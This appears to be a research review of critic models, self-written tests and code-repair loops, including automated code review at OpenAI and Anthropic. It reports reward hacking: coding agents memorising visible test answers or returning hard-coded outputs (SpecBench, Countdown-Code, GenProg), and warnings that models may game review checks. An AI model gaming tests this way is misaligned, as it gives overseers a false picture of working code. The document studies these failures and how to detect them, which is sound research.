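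Three other kinds of correction did no better. In the first, the writer revised the shared code that turns the four answers into a grade, using 57 topics for the revisions and 37 others for testing. Over four rounds, the change in alpha on the test topics ranged from −0.014 to +0.003. In the second, the writer revised the guidance in its own prompt, which lowered alpha by 0.010. In the third, it wrote new guidelines from ten graded topics, which lowered alpha on other topics by 0.017 in one year and 0.037 in another.

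The researchers' own design choices had the same problem. They rounded the mean grade down because single programs graded too generously on the collections they used for development. But single programs graded too harshly on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical articles set aside for testing. Rounding down gave an alpha of 0.508 there, and rounding to the nearest grade would have given 0.576.

### Choosing the examples

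Labeling one passage per grade raised alpha more than labeling the passages at the top of a search ranking, which a human assessor would probably read first. Agichtein and colleagues ranked the passages with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by how well their words match the query. Labels for the top three passages changed alpha by between −0.001 and +0.031, and all three changes could be due to chance. One label per grade, which takes only one more label, raised alpha by 0.054 to 0.104. The top passages probably helped so little because they don't cover all the grades.

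Adding more top hits helps, but 64 of them still did worse than 16 labels spread over the grades. On the same passages, alpha was 0.693, 0.569 and 0.715 with the 64 top hits, and 0.767, 0.643 and 0.762 with the 16 spread labels.

A badly balanced set of labels can make results worse. In a separate experiment, the writer received 64 labels per topic, but on average fewer than five were for relevant passages. Its programs marked 23–26% of the test passages as relevant, while the assessors had marked 50%. Alpha for the relevant-or-not decision was 0.33–0.38, compared with 0.50 without labels. The writer apparently treated the share of relevant passages among the labels as typical of the topic. Adding a note to the prompt that relevant passages were under-represented raised alpha to 0.41–0.46, though this gain could be due to chance.

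The researchers acknowledge that someone has to know the passages' grades before choosing a set that covers every grade. On Robust04, only 0.9% of the documents have the top grade, so an assessor who drew documents at random would have to read about 550 to find five with that grade. The gains from 16 labels therefore show the effect of well-chosen labels, and someone starting with an ungraded pool should expect smaller gains. The selection also uses the ground truth because it relies on grades for the whole pool, even when the scorer leaves out the chosen passages.

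Covering every kind of case is easier for ordinary programming tasks. Someone writing a specification can include examples of an empty input, a tie or a line with two dates without first labelling a large collection, but they have to think of those cases, which is the hard part.

### Tests that the model writes for itself

A model can also try to cover cases the reference examples miss by writing more tests. This takes no human effort and reveals no ground truth, so a blind critic may use them. But the model has to supply the expected outputs as well as the inputs, and it bases those outputs on the same understanding of the problem that it used to write the program.

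In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, four models from 2024 wrote ten tests for each problem and used the results to repair their programs. On HumanEval, 95–98% of the test inputs were valid and 85–90% of the expected outputs were correct. All ten outputs were correct for only 45–59% of the problems.

The table compares two kinds of feedback by the percentage of problems solved after one repair on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests for scoring. One kind was only a verdict that the program was wrong, and the other added the failing input, the expected output and the actual output.

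| Model | First program | Own tests: verdict only | Own tests: full details | Benchmark's tests: full details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 83.5 |

Every model did worse after repairing its programs with its own tests, and three of the four did worse still when they were given the details. The feedback in the last column came from the benchmark's own tests, so that result isn't blind, but it shows that the models could use details when the expected outputs were correct.

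Most of the losses are correct programs that the model broke. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a correct function to find a position in a list, but it also wrote a test that gave the expected output as 1 when the right answer was 4. When told of the mismatch, the model changed its correct reading of the problem to fit the test. If it had been told only that the program failed, it would have gone back to the specification without a wrong answer to aim for.

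This happens so often on easy problems because faulty test suites are more common there than faulty programs. GPT-4o's first program passed the original HumanEval tests for about 92 problems in 100, but about 41 in 100 of its test suites had at least one wrong expected output. A correct program always fails a test with a wrong expected output, so if the two kinds of mistake were independent, about 38 correct programs would fail, along with at most 8 faulty ones. The mistakes overlap to some extent, but in the experiments most of the programs that failed on the easier benchmarks were still correct.

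On contest problems, more of the first programs are wrong, so a failed test is more likely to reflect a real fault in the program. One repair with a bare verdict raised GPT-4o's score on these problems from 46.0% to 49.3%, while one with full details raised it only to 46.4%. The other three models' scores fell with either kind of feedback, but fell less with the bare verdict.

Writing more tests made the results slightly worse. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per problem instead of ten, the share of HumanEval suites with no wrong outputs fell from 59% to 48%, because the extra tests included harder cases. Hiding the expected outputs worked better. The model saw only the test inputs and the program's intermediate values, and had to judge whether those values were right. This raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval+ from 87.8% to 89.0%, although Llama 3 70B's fell from 73.8% to 70.1%.

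Tests are even less reliable when the model writes them after the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs from three benchmarks and had five newer models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code.

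The problem was the tests' expected outputs, not their inputs. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fault less frequently than the others, but their expected outputs were right more often. Tests written after the code tended to record what the code did. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that such a test passes on the faulty code and covers its lines, so a system that judges tests by passing and coverage will reward it. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (Li, 2026) describes a related effect in systems that repair tests until they run successfully, where the repairs drift towards checks that are easy to satisfy and poor at finding faults.

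### Training models to write better tests

A useful test needs an input that exposes a fault and a correct expected output for that input. These requirements conflict, because inputs that expose faults often have outputs that are hard to work out. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) trained models to produce both. On a hard set of faulty Python programs, Llama 3 8B solved 12% without tests. After three rounds of debugging, it solved 23% with tests from ordinary prompting and 29% with tests from the trained version.

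In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) measured the two requirements separately. They had Qwen3.5-9B write five tests per problem from the specification alone. They then ran the tests on known faulty programs and counted how many the inputs could expose if every expected output were right, and how many the fully correct tests did expose.

| Version of the model | Fully correct tests | Faults the inputs could expose | Faults exposed |
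|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.59% | 24.06% | 12.23% |
| Rewarded for correct tests, 50 steps | 47.04% | 21.60% | 14.36% |
| Also rewarded for revealing inputs, 50 steps | 40.66% | 24.43% | 13.67% |
| Also rewarded for revealing inputs, 75 steps | 42.54% | 25.27% | 14.15% |

Wrong outputs in the untrained model's tests roughly halved the number of faults it could have exposed. Training that rewarded only correctness made far more of the tests correct, but the model also chose inputs that revealed less. This version still exposed slightly more faults than the other trained versions, so the extra reward for choosing revealing inputs had not yet helped. Every version missed most of the faults.

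*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the test writer from the model that repairs the code. The test writer sees the bug report and the unrepaired code, but not the attempted repair. Its test must fail on the unrepaired code, and the system then freezes the test so that the repairing model can't weaken it. If one model wrote both, it might overlook empty lists in the repair and in the test, and the faulty repair would pass. Two models can still share a misunderstanding, but the repair no longer influences the test.

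The SWE-Bench Verified results show how much test quality matters. In the table, a valid test is one that fails on the unrepaired code and passes on the reference repair.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Bugs fixed, untrained repairer | Bugs fixed, trained repairer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen3.5-35B | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
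| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model hurt performance, much as the models' own tests had in the 2024 experiments, while tests from the trained one helped. Training relied on reference repairs, but the test writer had no access to them during evaluation. A strong model can also benefit from its own tests. GPT-5.6 went from 81.5% to 85.7% when it both wrote the tests and made the repairs. Part of these gains may come from the additional attempts, since the version without tests wasn't given the same amount of computation.

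One good test covers only part of a task. A typical SWE-Bench Pro task has several official tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it. GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score on this benchmark only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the official tests raised it to 73.4%.

Researchers disagree about how good the tests must be. *REAgent* (2026) reports that tests substantially improved its bug fixing even though only 23–46% of them were correct on average. That range starts close to the 22% at which tests did harm in ExecCritic, so the share of correct tests can't be the only factor. How much the repairing model relies on a failed test probably matters too.

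Writing tests may make little difference for agents that decide for themselves when to test. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage writing new test files. The number of bugs fixed, out of 500, changed by at most 13, and no difference was statistically significant. In their wider comparison, GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the tasks and fixed 71.8% of the bugs, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and fixed 63.4%. The files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Printing shows the agent what the program does without requiring it to predict the correct output, which is the main source of bad feedback, but the agent still has to recognise a wrong value.

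## How critic models judge code and how they are trained

A critic has to judge a whole program, often without a correct output for comparison. Its comments can contain a *verdict* (whether the program is right or wrong), a *diagnosis* (where the fault is and why it causes a failure) and *advice* (what to change). A critic can be good at one of these and poor at another, so a single accuracy figure may not predict whether its comments improve the code.

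### Verdict, diagnosis and advice

The first version of the archive's date function put the month first and crashed on undated notes. A critic might make any of these comments on it:

| Comment | Verdict | Diagnosis | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty. The slash pattern misses one-digit days, so widen it." | right | wrong | useless |
| "Faulty. On an undated note the second search finds nothing. Catch every error and return `None`." | right | right | harmful |
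| "Correct, though this archive may want the day first." | wrong | missing | useful |

The slash pattern already accepts one-digit days. Catching every error would stop the crash, but the function would also return `None` for "7 Sept 2020" because it can't look up the shortened month, so a real date would be lost without an error message. The last comment contains a correct repair, but a loop that stops when the critic answers "correct" would never apply it.

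*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a real comment with a similar gap between the diagnosis and the suggested fix. A function was supposed to open only files inside the directory `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, flagged the check as insecure because a user could get round it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) or a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir2`. It suggested the Python function `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust check. `commonpath` would reject `/safedir2`, but it only compares the text of paths and doesn't follow links, so using it would fix only one of the two problems.

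Some researchers now score these outputs separately. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) found that an untrained critic scored passing programs above failing ones 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 38% at naming the type of failure, measured by F1, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many failures it found. The paper's trained critic reached 73% at ranking programs and 65% at naming failures. Even the trained critic's diagnosis is modest, since an executor reports types such as "timeout" or "syntax error" without any judgment. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the advice of a small critic trained to imitate a much stronger one. The small critic became nearly as good at naming the writer's errors, but only 29% of its comments gave correct and specific guidance, compared with 67% for the stronger model. Another 53% of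 the small critic's comments pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a writer produces 100 programs, of which 20 are faulty. A critic catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 faulty programs | 16 | 4 |
| 80 sound programs | 12 | 68 |

The critic raises 28 flags, and 16 of them are right. It catches 80% of the faults (its *recall*), but only 57% of its flags are right (its *precision*).

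If the writer acts on all 28 flags, it rewrites 16 faulty programs and 12 that already worked. Suppose it repairs half of the faulty programs and breaks a quarter of the working ones. It gains 8 correct programs and loses 3, which raises the total from 80 to 85. If it breaks all 12 because the critic's feedback requires a change in what each program does, the total falls to 76, which is worse than if it had ignored the critic.

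In general, let $\pi$ be the share of programs that are faulty, $s$ the share of faults caught, $f$ the share of sound programs flagged, $r$ the chance of repairing a flagged faulty program and $b$ the chance of breaking a flagged sound one. The change in the share of correct programs is

$$\Delta = \pi s r - (1-\pi) f b.$$

The same critic does worse when it reviews a better writer. If only 5 programs in 100 are faulty, it flags about 18, and 4 of those flags are correct. At the same rates of repairing and breaking code, the writer fixes 2 faulty programs and breaks between 3 and 4 working ones. The same pattern appeared when models repaired easy programs using their own unreliable tests. A strong writer therefore needs either a critic with a much lower false-alarm rate or the ability to reject the critic's advice.

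### Predicting test results

One way to train a critic is to have it guess what the tests would show. *CodeRL*, an early example from 2022, used a critic that gave only a verdict. The researchers sampled programs from the writer, ran them on each problem's unit tests and sorted the results into four outcomes: compile error, runtime error, failed test and passed test. For a problem $D$ and a program $W$ with outcome $u$, *CodeRL* (2022) minimises

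$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log p_\phi(u \mid W, D),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. The loss is small when the critic gave the true outcome a high probability.

The critic produces estimates for the parts of a program, not written comments. During training, these estimates give the writer a more detailed reward than a single result for the whole program. On a new problem, the system keeps the programs that pass the example tests, the critic selects an opening section of each that it judges likely to lead to a passing program, and the writer regenerates the rest. Reinforcement learning with this critic raised the share of MBPP problems solved at least once in 80 samples from 60.2% to 63.0%. The MBPP prompts contained all three tests, so the score was not measured on held-out tests.

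*Aletheia* (2026) studies verifiers that judge code without running it, because few coding problems come with runnable programs and good test cases. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trains one model both to write programs and to judge question–solution pairs, and rewards it for correct verdicts.

### Human ratings and planted bugs

Test results can't show whether a written comment is clear or whether it mentions a fault that doesn't exist. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used human ratings instead. The critic was meant to help people who rate ChatGPT's answers, not to drive a repair loop, and training it took several steps:

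1. A contractor took an answer containing code, planted a subtle bug in it and described the bug as a reviewer would. The contractor was asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractor rated whether each one caught the planted bug, whether it included invented problems or nitpicks, and how good it was overall.
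3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

At inference time, a search over 28 samples per input chose the critique $c$ with the highest $r(c) + \lambda n(c)$. Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and a larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques.

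The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for. The contractors agreed with each other less on unaltered code, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. For naturally occurring bugs, according to the paper's abstract, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, gives 63% as the preference over ChatGPT's critiques, so it is unclear which comparison the figure refers to.

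CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, fewer than ChatGPT did but far more than human reviewers. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts reported fewer of these false bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than reviewers working without it. Raising $\lambda$ caught more real bugs but also produced more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance was best for training data.

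They also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic found mistakes that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its flags did not point to a serious problem, as expected when serious problems are rare.

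### Rewarding the critic when the repair works

A repair loop offers a more direct measure of a critique: whether the revised program passes. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic on this measure and called the method CTRL. Let $x$ be the problem, $y'$ the first program, $c$ the critique and $y$ the revision. The critic $Q_\theta$ learns to maximise

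$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(y)], \qquad c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y'), \quad y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y', c),$$

where $R(y)$ is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The writer $\pi$ stays fixed, so the only way to earn more reward is to write critiques that it can use.

Most critiques of a hard program don't lead to a working fix, so the researchers started with supervised training. They ran each program and had the critic write a critique using a hint based on the result. For a partly correct program, the hint contained the error and the failing test. They then removed the hints and trained the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the code alone.

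Reinforcement learning came next. The critic wrote a group of critiques for the same program, the writer made one revision for each, and the sandbox ran the revisions. Each critique received the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one critique in four leads to a passing program, it gets about +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each.

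The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of contest problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the writer. All figures are percentages of all the problems.

| Critic | Correct at the end | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained, reading only the code | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained, also using test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| CTRL, supervised training only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
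| CTRL, fully trained | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, fully trained, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

Supervised training raised the average F1 score of the critic's verdicts from 61.2% to 68.6%, but the critic's advice led the code-writing model to break nearly two in five of the programs that had been correct. The second stage, reinforcement learning, mostly improved the advice. It cut this damage by more than two-thirds, while the F1 score rose only to 69.1%.

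The fully trained critic, reading only the problem and the code, did as well in one round as the untrained critic that used test results. The loop ends when the critic's verdict is "correct", so stopping doesn't require an oracle.

The benefit partly carried over to a stronger writer. With GPT-4o as the writer, five rounds of CTRL raised the CodeContests score from 20.61% to 25.45%. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 32.32% to 34.11%, but GPT-4o reached 35.54% with the untrained Qwen critic. Revised programs also timed out more often. With the Qwen writer, timeouts on LiveCodeBench rose from 10.5% to 16.6% after one round.

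### Learning from ground truth while staying blind

CTRL used the tests for every training problem, and some of its hints included expected outputs. Its critic was evaluated on different problems, whose ground truth it had not seen. A critic for labelling programs could likewise train on topics with human grades and then review a program for a topic whose grades are hidden.

This holds only if the training and scoring tasks differ by more than their names. Cao and He removed training prompts that closely resembled prompts in their benchmarks, along with near-duplicate functions. Gandhi and colleagues trained on different tasks from those in their benchmark, but took them from the same software projects. Their critic could have learned how those projects work, which is legitimate knowledge for a reviewer but makes the result a weaker guide to performance on unfamiliar projects.

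### Using the critic only where it agrees with execution

CTRL trains the critic and leaves the writer alone. ExecuCritic trains both at once, which creates a risk that the writer will learn to please a mistaken critic. Cao and He limit this risk by checking the critic against the executor on every problem. The writer produces eight programs, the executor gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0, and the critic gives each a score $\hat{s}_i$ between 0 and 1. The writer then learns from the advantage

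$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i,$$

where $A_i$ and $S_i$ are the rewards and the critic's scores, each standardised within the group, $\alpha$ is a fixed weight of 0.5, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the rewards and the scores.

For example, suppose that in a smaller group two programs pass and two fail, and the critic scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, in that order. The tests alone give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. The correlation $\rho$ is 0.89, so the combined advantages are 1.61, 1.15, −1.15 and −1.61, and the writer learns more from the passing program that the critic rated higher. If the scores were unrelated to the results, $\rho$ would be near zero and the critic's term would have almost no effect. If the critic ranks programs backwards, $\rho$ is negative, which reverses the effect of its scores. When all eight programs fail, the correlation is undefined and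 the rule gives no basis for trusting the critic, which limits its use on hard problems.

The critic learns from the same runs. For a passing program with score $\hat{s}^+$ and a failing one with score $\hat{s}^-$, its loss combines three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(v) + \beta \max\bigl(0,\, m - (\hat{s}^+ - \hat{s}^-)\bigr) - \gamma \log p(z).$$

The first term rewards the correct verdict $v$, and the second encourages a gap of at least $m$ between the two scores. The third applies only to failed programs and rewards the correct failure type $z$.

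With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for reinforcement learning without a critic. The average was 46.0% when the critic's term was always at full strength and 45.2% without the term. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking the critic's reliability.

The 48.3% comes from a loop that uses hidden-test results, though. The critic ranks eight candidates, the executor runs the top three, and the critic comments if all three fail, for up to three rounds. Cao and He define the executor in terms of the hidden tests, so the loop can stop when a candidate passes the same tests that determine the score. Comparisons between versions of the method are better evidence than the 48.3% itself, provided every version used the same loop.

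### Critics that steer without writing code

A critic that writes out the repair is doing the work of the model it advises. Gandhi and colleagues measured how often this happens when Claude Opus 4.6 advises a coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and editing files. The agent, Qwen3-32B, fixed 40.6% of the bugs in SWE-Bench Verified when the critic could suggest exact code and commands, 26.8% when the critic gave only general guidance, and 8.8% with no critic. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks with detailed advice, at least 30% of the final code came straight from the critic. Much of the higher score therefore reflects Opus's own programming ability.

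Their own critics have 4 or 8 billion parameters, fewer than the agents they advise, and give only general guidance. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the agent's recent work, checks it for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and suggests a direction in a sentence or two. It learned first by imitating Opus. To make the 4B critic's guidance less vague, the researchers then had it write ten critiques at each point, and a language model picked the best and the worst. Training on these pairs maximised

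$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_c \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_c \mid z)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(f_r \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_r \mid z)}\right),$$

where $z$ is the agent's work so far, $f_c$ the chosen critique, $f_r$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the critic before this stage and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The value rises as the critic comes to favour the chosen critique more strongly than it did before.

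| Agent | Bugs fixed, no critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

With the better of the 4B and 8B critics for each agent, the gains ranged from 5.6 to 16.0 points. Some of this comes from agents submitting their work within the step limit more often, which has little to do with judging code. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in only 36% of tasks alone and in 79% with the trained 4B critic, and the setup includes a reminder to submit when few steps remain. The reported figures also use whichever interval, five steps or ten, scored better on the benchmark, which slightly favours the critics.

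### Code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies now use critics on working software, where no hidden answer key exists. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) start from the problem that coding systems produce more code than people can check thoroughly. They treat automated review as one of several monitors, alongside checks on a model's reasoning and actions. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that the reviewer reads every internal pull request (a proposed change to the code) and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer works much better when it can read the whole repository than when it sees only the changed lines. The same Codex model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same errors in both roles.

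OpenAI accepts more missed bugs from its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of the company's work. Developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. This figure doesn't measure the reviewer's precision, because developers can follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one. Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game the checks.

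*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) is Anthropic's account of how it checks each change to Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of the code. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced the code. The earlier finding that models write weaker tests after seeing their own faulty code is a reason to expect the fresh context to help. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate security review follows. Open findings from either review block the change, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it.

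The votes are meant to reduce false alarms. Suppose three verifiers examine each of the 28 flags from the earlier example, and each verifier confirms 90% of the real faults and 30% of the false alarms. If a flag needs two votes, about 16 real faults and 3 false alarms remain, which raises precision from 57% to 86%. This assumes that the verifiers make independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they are all the same model. Anthropic's documentation for the review product it sells describes two measures that could help: each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a verification step checks the findings against the code's actual behavior.

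The published results are encouraging but hard to interpret. From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much the reviewers contributed, and the share of undone changes doesn't capture faults the team didn't notice. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16%. Developers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*, but some may ignore false alarms without marking them. Osmani's *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (2026) reports that, in a separate internal test on generating structured files, a grader with a written list of criteria raised success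 by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop.

Critics can also keep a loop running long after it stops being useful. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

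## What held-out tests reveal and what they miss

A repair loop usually ends when the visible tests pass or the critic finds no more problems, but the program can still be wrong. GenProg, a repair system that predates language models, once passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, because the test checked only whether the output was in order. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a study of coding agents that cheat on tests, recounts the case.

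In 2015, Smith and colleagues scored automatic program repairs on tests that had not been used to make the repairs. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, they found that some repairs overfitted the tests used to make them, as did some fixes written by novice programmers.

### The gap and how to read it

For a program $c$, let $s_{\text{vis}}(c)$ be the share of visible tests it passes and $s_{\text{held}}(c)$ the share of held-out tests. The gap is

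$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{vis}}(c) - s_{\text{held}}(c).$$

A program that passes all 20 visible tests and 12 of 20 held-out tests has a gap of 40 percentage points between its two pass rates. A small gap does not mean the program is good, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

The meaning of a positive gap depends on how the researchers divided the tests. If they split one collection at random, a program written without seeing any of the tests should do equally well on both halves, on average, so a positive average gap shows that the loop has fitted its programs to the visible half. If the held-out tests are harder, a program can show a gap without any such fitting.

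### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of held-out test, which combines features that the visible tests check one at a time. A coding agent gets a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. A reference program passes both the visible and held-out tests, so they are at least possible to satisfy.

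The agents scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points with each of three search methods. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). Size poorly predicts the gap on any one task (R² = 0.21).

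Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so tests of single features cover less and less of what can go wrong. The benchmark's design probably adds to the trend, because the short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long programs are about nine times the size. Some of the growth may therefore come from having fewer tests relative to program size rather than from any change in how agents behave on long tasks.

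More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, which stayed above zero throughout the runs and often widened among the worst tenth. Search methods that keep the candidate with the best visible score can discard a better program. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search instead selected a program that had memorised the visible tests' answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

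Giving the agents visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points. A test can show an agent that two features don't work together, but the agent still has to be able to fix the problem.

Stronger models, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Weak and strong models scored about the same on the visible tests, so a user who saw only those scores could not have told them apart.

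### Bugs, ambiguity and cheating

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap". *Reward hacking* means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. They argue, correctly if the tests are fair, that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. They conclude that a positive gap must come from gaming the visible tests, but this doesn't follow, because a program can fall short of a specification without anyone gaming the tests.

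In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) didn't count passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as evidence of hacking, because ordinary mistakes also produce programs that do this. Instead, they had a model read each program and look for answers copied from the visible tests or fixed outputs chosen to pass them. The model's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

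One example is a function that adds up how long a game character stays poisoned when attacks may overlap. It used a general method but handled overlaps wrongly, and none of the visible tests included overlaps. Another program listed the visible inputs with their correct outputs and returned zero for anything else.

The archive's date function allows a comparison of the two readings. Suppose there are ten held-out lines: five ordinary ones, two without a date, two with two dates in slashes, and the one with a file number. Where a line has two dates, the archive's labellers recorded the first. Three programs pass all three visible tests:

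| Program | Held-out lines passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bug: the repaired function, which takes the file number for a date | 9 of 10 | 10 |
| Ambiguous specification: `last_date`, which returns the last date in a line | 8 of 10 | 20 |
| Lookup table: stores the three example answers and returns `None` for every other line | 2 of 10 | 80 |

Under SpecBench's interpretation, all three programs are gaming. That is right about the lookup table but misleading about the bug, which came from a pattern that was too loose. It is least helpful for `last_date`, which loses points only because the specification leaves unclear which date to return. Khalifa and colleagues' approach would flag only the lookup table, but it requires someone to read the code and use judgment on borderline programs.

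The size of the gap can't replace that reading. If the writer had added one memorised answer for an awkward visible test to a sound function, the gap would be small. An honestly built program can have a larger gap, as Zhao and colleagues found when they tested a 186,000-line C compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler under human supervision, using a standard collection of over 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones.

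Nearly all the failures were on invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks that valid programs run correctly, but not that the compiler rejects invalid ones. Nobody had tuned this compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, so its 14.5-point gap cannot show that anyone gamed them. Half of the held-out tests (150 of 299) came from the collection used to develop the compiler. The gap was probably larger on tests that were new to the compiler.

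Zhao and colleagues also inspected a sample of the agents' programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built each feature separately, and the parts could not share the information that a combined query needs. They don't regard this as deliberate either. The evidence therefore supports reading the gap only as a measure of how far the visible score overstates the held-out score, whatever the reason. That is enough for someone who wants an accurate score, but improving the loop also requires knowing the reason, because a bug calls for better tests, an ambiguity for a clearer specification, and a lookup table for closer supervision of the writer.

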